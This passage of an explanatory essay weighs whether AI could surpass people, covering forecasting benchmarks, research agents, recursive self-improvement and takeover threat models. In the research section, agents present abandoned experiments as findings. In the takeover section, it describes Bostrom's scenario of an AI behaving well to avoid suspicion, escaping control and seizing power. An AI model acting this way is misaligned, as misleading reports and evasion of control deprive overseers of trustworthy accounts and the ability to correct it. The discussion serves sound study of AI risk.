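B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, so her score is 0.07. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Misplaced confidence raises the score sharply. If the first event had not happened, its squared error would have been 0.64 and her score 0.27, worse than always saying 50%.

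It also gives a precise meaning to irreducible error. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can reduce, and the second comes from the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% expects to score 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. So a difference of only 0.01 can mean that one forecaster is wrong by ten percentage points and the other is exactly right.

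### AI against the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark uses "market" questions, taken from sites where people bet on or predict events, and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data such as share prices. All the questions are about future events, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

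AI has been catching up quickly with human forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If the superforecasters' probabilities had all been exactly right, that gap would mean GPT-4.5 was typically off by about 14 percentage points. In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

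The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from a company called Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The test therefore didn't detect a difference in accuracy, but this doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range* notes that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month.

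The human forecasts are also old. The institute last questioned superforecasters in 2024, so they and the newest models answered different questions, and the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, had warned that early rankings can mislead. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but only one still did in April. The firm attributes such short-lived parity to noise in a small sample. It has an obvious interest in the result, but a lead that disappears within weeks is weak evidence of greater skill.

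A more basic objection is that entrants receive the current market price with each market question, so a program that simply copied the price would do well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. After allowing for the number of comparisons, he found that none beat the price and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores may therefore partly reflect the skill of the bettors who set the price.

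In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting site, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people third and fourth.

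One contest is not enough to rank forecasters, because luck strongly affects results over a few dozen questions. The AI company Preseen came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in the next one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. But The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* puts the users of Kalshi and its rival Polymarket in the millions, and among so many people, the best few returns will be due in large part to luck.

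Much of AI's strength in forecasting again comes from speed. Telling the Future says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans. Human forecasters usually have to make a rough judgement instead of doing such research.

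Developers can also rerun a system on old questions, with later information removed, until they find instructions that work. Scores from such reruns can be unreliable because some later information may slip through. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. The system's developers acknowledged that leaks had affected 1.65% of the search results. Even a few leaks could matter, because the lead was only 0.003 and a single article that reveals the outcome can turn a 60% forecast into a 99% one.

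AI seems weaker on conditional questions, such as "if we did this, what would happen?". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models at the time did significantly worse on them, and the experts whom the blogger Scott Alexander consulted believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters. A minister deciding whether to cut police funding needs an answer to this kind of question, because even an accurate forecast of next year's crime rate would not show how much of it was due to the cut.

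Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI is roughly level with the best individuals and not clearly ahead. Ren, a critic of the essay, gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained forecasters working without AI. Beating superforecasters would count, and so would beating a well-regarded forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. The ForecastBench results available by August met neither condition.

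### How much of the remaining error is chance?

AI might have matched superforecasters because both are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, or it might be about to overtake them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the second possibility about a 70% chance.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and cinema takings, argues for a nearby limit on forecasting accuracy. In the study, prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. If thousands of motivated bettors could improve so little on a formula, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

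Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a game with a known result. In the sports data, the markets scored about 0.04 Brier points better than a forecaster who always said 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat an uninformed guess by about 0.13 points. People have therefore already removed more uncertainty on Metaculus questions than the sports data would suggest was possible.

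The history of forecasting also supports Alexander. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Much of what looked like chance to the regular forecasters was avoidable error. The same could be true of the superforecasters' errors, though each improvement leaves less error to remove.

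To estimate how much room for improvement is left, Alexander assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. He then asks what probability, on average, such an AI would give to events that the market priced at 50% and that went on to happen.

| Assumed size of the improvement | Average probability |
|---|---|
| As large as the gain from simple models to prediction markets | 54% |
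| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, over ordinary professionals | 56% |
| As large as the lead of chess programs over the best players | 62% |

The first figure is more significant on the Brier scale than it looks. If the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, so that events it called 70% likely happened 70% of the time, it would score 0.23 on these questions instead of 0.25. That improvement of 0.02 is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5. An average of 62% would bring the score down to 0.19. Alexander stresses that these are analogies, and some of his inputs are guesses, but the analogies show that AI could become clearly superhuman at forecasting and still be unable to say who will win a close election.

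### Judgement in research

Unlike a forecaster, who receives a question that somebody else has framed, a researcher also has to decide what would answer a question and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an AI agent could do this, using two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given each paper's central question, but not its methods or findings. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics chips for experiments and internet access. An author of the original paper then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

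The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the researchers' question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were similar to the original authors'. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped them within ten hours, and presented the failures as findings. In the work on personalities, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap".

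The agents could also get criticism from AI reviewers, and much of it matched what the human experts said later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the same results instead of rethinking the experiments. The AI reviews listed serious faults next to trivial ones, so part of the problem was that the agents couldn't tell which faults mattered. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they can't confirm this because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

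The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because the original authors had spent months on the same questions. But lack of time doesn't explain the results, since both agents stopped early and spent less than half of their model budget. A more serious problem is that the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also publicly argued that AI would progress more slowly than many expect. The researchers published the reviews so that others could judge. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

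Two papers are a small sample, and the results don't show how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would perform. But they support the idea that training on checkable tasks improves checkable work first. The agents could see whether their code ran, but they had no automatic way to check whether an experiment was too small to justify its conclusion.

### Running a business

Business strategy has even fewer good comparisons between machines and people. In 2025 the company Andon Labs asked language models to run a vending machine over several simulated months, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the only person tested, who played once for about five hours. Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with.

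A harder version of the test has no human baseline. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in a simulated year, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. If that estimate is right, the model could have made much more, but we don't know how close a competent shopkeeper would come to $63,000. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop with real customers in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost and let staff talk it into discounts.

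### Why is superiority harder to establish here?

Important decisions are rare, and their results arrive slowly. Suppose an AI adviser makes the right choice 60% of the time and an experienced executive 50% of the time. It would take about 200 decisions to have a good chance of showing that the AI's success rate is above 50%. A company that makes ten such decisions a year would need 20 years, by which time the AI would be long out of date. The company also would not know how the options it rejected would have turned out.

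Experts also disagree about what good work is. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. An AI-written paper that passes such a review is therefore weak evidence of the AI's ability, especially if the developer doesn't say how many others were rejected. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

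A very persuasive system is also hard to assess, because it can win over the people assessing it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A board that questions an AI about its business plan might hear dozens of claims in 15 minutes, with no time to check them, and come away impressed by an ordinary plan. The board's ratings could not show whether the AI was superhuman at strategy or only at persuasion. The reviewers of the two AI papers were harder to impress, but they had spent months on the questions and had the text in front of them.

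One partial remedy is to require the adviser to give numerical forecasts. Before the board adopts a plan, the AI could state the probability that sales will exceed a given figure within a year, and the board could later calculate the AI's Brier score over many such forecasts. This would reward accuracy rather than eloquence. But the board could score only the forecasts for plans the company carries out, and choosing well also depends on the forecasts for plans it rejects.

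## Would superiority in one field spread to others?

AI's abilities could stay as uneven as they are now for decades. I. J. Good gave a reason to doubt this in 1965, which is that a machine might excel at designing machines, and it might then design ones that excel in other fields.

### Good's argument

Good started from a machine that already surpassed people at everything. A more modest version needs only a machine that surpasses them at AI research:

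1. Designing AI systems is an intellectual activity.
2. A system that is better at it than people can design a better system than people can.
3. The new system is better at design too, so it can design another, and so on.
4. The later systems will far surpass people in every field, although the first one surpassed them in only one.

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it might not, even if AI did all the research. Step 3 assumes that the systems get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If each new system is only half as big an advance as the last, the advances continue forever but never add up to more than twice the first.

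Step 4 assumes that progress in AI research produces progress elsewhere. A system might be very good at making AI programs run on fewer chips, yet each new program it produced could be as bad as the last at comforting a widow or running a ministry.

People usually call the process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for different things. Two of the nine economists who wrote the paper list the rival definitions in an informal note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, which has existed for years. Others reserve it for a system that builds its successor with no human help, which no company claims to have.

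### How long would each improvement take?

A simple model shows when the process speeds up. Software efficiency here means how much work an AI can do on a given set of chips, so when it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally able copies. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far brings r doublings of efficiency.

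One more doubling of efficiency then requires 1/r doublings of the research total. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many copies are working on it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) take very different lengths of time:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
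|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and note that in nature it normally levels off into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where AI research would level off.

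Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. If progress has been steady, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. They also cite estimates that efficiency has grown 2.5 times a year for the largest models, or 10 times a year when all stages of training are counted. With the same growth in effort, r would be about 0.8 or 2.1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

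Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency is not, r is lower than the estimate of 1.

### What happens when chips are scarce?

AI systems that do AI research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

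Suppose that AI labour accounts for a share a of research effort, and experiments on a fixed stock of chips account for the rest. Doubling efficiency then multiplies effort by only 2^a, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. If r = 1.2 and research needs no experiments (a = 1), each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If experiments account for half of the effort (a = 0.5), each doubling takes 26% more time, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

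This may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. But it may be too optimistic if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, since experiments would then have to grow with the models. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

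The number of chips isn't fixed, since better AI brings in money that companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but expect it to work more slowly. A company can copy a program in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original computing power, so it becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. However much AI improves that step, training can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

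### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They multiplied r by the number of points on Epoch AI's capability index that a gain in efficiency brings, and by the increase in research productivity that each point brings. If the product were above 1, progress would accelerate without any extra people or chips.

They take r as 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the index, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, because 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1. They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

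That makes the product about 0.59. An initial gain of 1% in efficiency would eventually lead to another 0.59%, then another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. On these figures AI more than doubles the effect of other improvements but can't keep progress accelerating by itself.

The METR note calls the calculation "very loose", and the 9% is the weakest number in it. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out that the product will soon pass 1.

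The speed of progress can't settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In that model, progress can be fast without the feedback amplifying itself, for example because a company has bought many more chips. The feedback can also pass the threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating.

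### From coder to superintelligence

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. It starts with superiority at programming and moves through a series of milestones, which the group defined as follows in its December 2025 model:

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
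| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all of the project's research, including the choice of experiments |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outperform the best human researcher by about twice as much as the best outperforms the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by about twice as much as they outperform the median professional |

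The first three milestones concern AI research only, and the last two cover nearly everything. The forecast therefore assumes, as step 4 of Good's argument does, that a system good enough at AI research can produce systems that are good at other things. The forecast's last milestone is also much easier to reach than the standard set by Genewein and colleagues, which requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts.

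In *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, AI replaces human coders in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that later updates from the group's leaders still predict a singularity fairly soon.

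Naam thinks these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. He looks at OpenAI's data on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that its agents could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence that agents are less useful in real work than their test scores suggest. But an automated coder doesn't have to succeed at every task on the first attempt, and an agent that fails half the time can still speed up research if people can spot its failures with little effort.

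### What the companies report

Nearly all the evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from the companies that do the research. They evaluate themselves, choose what to publish, and sell the systems.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It didn't work entirely on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

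According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated how automated it was. The index would therefore be too high if Claude overrates AI's contribution. It also measures AI's share of the work rather than its effect on speed, and Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

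An outside study by METR reached a different conclusion two months later. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

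METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see. That is still better than having only the company's own account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

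In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate for individual tasks, the company as a whole would speed up much less, by Amdahl's law. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company.

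OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives success rates for real tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers decide what to delegate, so part of the rise may come from better task choices rather than better agents.

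The rates vary widely even within this one profession. The agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved starting one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey of 101 staff in which the median respondent would rather lose 40% of their team for three months than lose the agents.

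OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026 than before. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI. That contrasts with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The companies may really differ, but they also used different measures, and no outsider has examined OpenAI's data in the same way.

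AI is clearly speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one company. Good's argument holds only if the acceleration continues after the numbers of people and chips stop growing. The studies so far can't test that because both are still growing quickly.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the strong claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this claim needs very good evidence, because few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, and that the arguments of Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers don't provide it.

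A defender can reply that the acceleration wouldn't have to last long. With r = 2, software would become about 1,000 times as efficient in little more than three years. That could take AI far past people at research even if growth then stopped. This reply weakens Thorstad's objection but doesn't remove it, since the defender still has to show that r is above 1.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His main example is the 18-fold rise in the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving. But over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly a millionfold. About four doublings of research effort therefore came with about 20 doublings of transistors, equivalent to an r of nearly 5. If better chips had themselves supplied the extra researchers, progress would have accelerated rapidly. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't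 rule out an explosion, though AI software may not bring returns as good as those from chips, whose makers had decades of room to shrink the parts.

He also objects that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that chips and energy have physical limits. The calculations above support his first point, because a need for experiments can turn an accelerating process into a slowing one. Physical limits are less of a problem in the short run, because software running on existing chips can still improve, and brains show that a great deal of intelligence can run on far less power.

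Thorstad's remaining objection is that ability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this, with ten times as much effective computation adding roughly 15 points on Epoch's index and a hundred times as much adding only about 30. A million-fold gain in efficiency would not make a system a million times as intelligent, even if that comparison had a clear meaning.

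But points on an index don't have a fixed practical value. If each point made AI researchers 15% more productive, 15 points would make them about eight times as productive. Good's argument depends on how much each gain in ability helps with the next one, which Thorstad's evidence about test scores doesn't measure. His objections refute Good's "unquestionably", but they don't show that a shorter acceleration is unlikely or settle whether it would spread to other fields.

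### Has skill in mathematics and code carried over?

Since developers began training AI on tasks whose results can be checked, it has improved most at mathematics and programming. If superiority spreads easily, the same systems should also have improved at work very unlike either.

Some evidence suggests that it would. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete the tasks on its own. A later model in the same general-purpose line completed them about 20 times as fast as the best earlier human result. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, credits general improvement rather than special training in robotics. However, getting such a robot to do something mostly involves writing and correcting programs, so the result may show only that programming skill helps with programming a robot. Programs that control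 a robot arm directly are still much slower than a person operating it.

Other results show that a high score in one field can reveal little about another. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model in a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In a test with questions about scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8% and experts with doctorates scored 83.5%.

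The same problem appeared in February 2026, when 53 models were asked whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Forty-two recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Few people who could win an olympiad medal would make that mistake. A later study of six models found that the short distance affected their answers many times more than the purpose of the trip did.

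These models are older than the ones that produced the famous proofs, so some of the gaps may have closed. The uneven success rates inside OpenAI are more recent and concern tasks much more alike than algebra and clocks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers measure this unevenness in each model instead of relying on a single score.

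Abilities can also rise together without one causing another. Pachocki reports that strong abilities in mathematics and computer security both appeared in OpenAI's models after their error score for predicting text fell below a certain level. Better prediction could have improved both. A shared cause like this would also explain why one factor accounts for most of the differences between language models on benchmarks. Improving the general model may therefore improve it in many fields at once, but a lead gained through special practice in one field might not spread to others.

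Pachocki expects AI's progress in mathematics to preview its progress in AI research. He says that after an upgrade, one model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another, and that something similar could happen in the first stage of training "as soon as 2027". One weakness in the comparison is that a program can check a formal proof at once, while testing a new training idea on a large model may take weeks of expensive computation.

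Even if skill doesn't carry over by itself, an AI that was excellent at AI research could spread its lead in the way Good described, by building systems for other fields. People have already built one for predicting protein structures, AlphaFold, which learned from decades of laboratory measurements. An AI doing this research might do the same for weather, materials or translation within months. It would have more trouble with diplomacy or raising children, where there are few reliable records of what works and new results take years.

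Developers could test direct transfer by training one of two copies of a large model on mathematics for several extra months, then comparing both copies at unrelated work such as negotiation or nursing advice. The published experiments of this kind use small models and mostly test them on other problems in mathematics or science.

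## Which abilities would give an AI power over people?

If superiority in one field doesn't spread to others, an AI could stay far ahead of people in a few fields and behind them in the rest. It could still be dangerous. Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend only on claim (b), about the fields that matter most, not on claim (c), about virtually all fields. But many superhuman abilities pose no threat. Chess programs have played better than any human for about twenty years, and this has given them no power over people.

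### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another guide from the reading group on his book, summarises what each would allow a machine to do. The table's last column adds an obstacle that each ability would not remove by itself.

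| Superpower | What it would allow | A remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities and acquiring ones it lacks | Too few chips for the experiments |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents | Nobody to carry out the plan |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and getting people to act | Rules that require several people to approve a decision |
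| Hacking | Stealing computing power, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control | Equipment with no network connection |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance systems and space transport | No laboratory or factory |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for a takeover | Banks and courts that can freeze its accounts |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. To have the hacking superpower, a system would have to outdo all the world's security engineers together, along with the software they use. It could lose the superpower without getting any worse at hacking if its opponents caught up.

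A machine would not need all six at the start. If it were good enough at AI research, it could build the social skills it lacked, much as Good's machine would design its successors. Bostrom's example of a takeover has four stages:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of this work, and an intelligence explosion gives it any superpowers it doesn't yet have.
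3. It makes a long-term plan, behaves well to avoid suspicion and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't resist.

The scenario depends mostly on stage 2, the intelligence explosion. If the returns to AI research were too low for one, the machine would have only the uneven abilities it already had.

### Carlsmith's lower bar

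In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, says that a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller programs, but together they must be able to do these tasks with almost no human help. His version of the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on one machine dominating the world.

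The words "in today's world" make the list of tasks depend on circumstances. An AI that could take over any drone would seriously threaten an army that relied on drones, but hardly threaten one that didn't. Carlsmith accepts that his standard is imprecise and says he deliberately set it low, so it will include some systems that pose little danger.

He thinks a dangerous system would need three properties: advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and enough understanding of the world to work out what would happen if it gained power over people. AlphaFold doesn't plan, and although AlphaGo does, its model of the world covers only the Go board. Programs like these could still make their owners more powerful, which is a different kind of danger.

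*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) weakens the condition further, to AI that can do many important tasks at least as well as humans. Developers will meet a weaker condition sooner. But the weaker the condition, the harder it is to explain how the AI could overcome eight billion people who are about as capable as it is.

### Could numbers be enough?

AIs might gain power over people because there would be a great many copies of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. He leaves aside why they would want to. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

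He estimates their number from the computing power needed to train the first human-level system. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If the developer then used the same amount of computing to run copies, it would get

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

of work. That is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each, equal to 6% of the world's working-age population. Since the copies would not sleep, they would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion people in full-time jobs. Karnofsky expects them to earn money, rent more computers and multiply further.

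The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run a copy. If a copy needed ten times as much computing to run, there would be 32 million copies. Language models have had a much lower ratio than he assumes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each word fragment in the training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for each fragment it reads or writes. The computing used for training could therefore process about three times as many fragments as the training text contained.

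Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion fragments of text. Training on a fragment takes about three times as much computing as producing one, so the same computing could produce 45 trillion. A copy that wrote ten fragments a second would produce 315 million in a year, so Meta could run about 140,000 copies for a year. That is about the size of a large company's staff, too few to rival humanity. Llama 3.1 was also well below the human level at most work, and newer models write far more before they answer.

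The lower figure might soon be out of date, however. If the computation needed for a fixed task kept falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it has been, the same chips could run about 1,000 times as many copies after five years, or 140 million. Companies also own far more chips than they use for any one training run. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a non-specialist's reply to Karnofsky, calls his conclusion plausible but questions whether it depends on such large numbers.

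The copies would have to act together to gain power over people, however many there were. Large groups of agents waste effort on coordination, and capable models have failed to help each other even when helping had no downside for them. A hundred million copies would not gain that power just by each doing a separate job for a different employer.

### From ability to power

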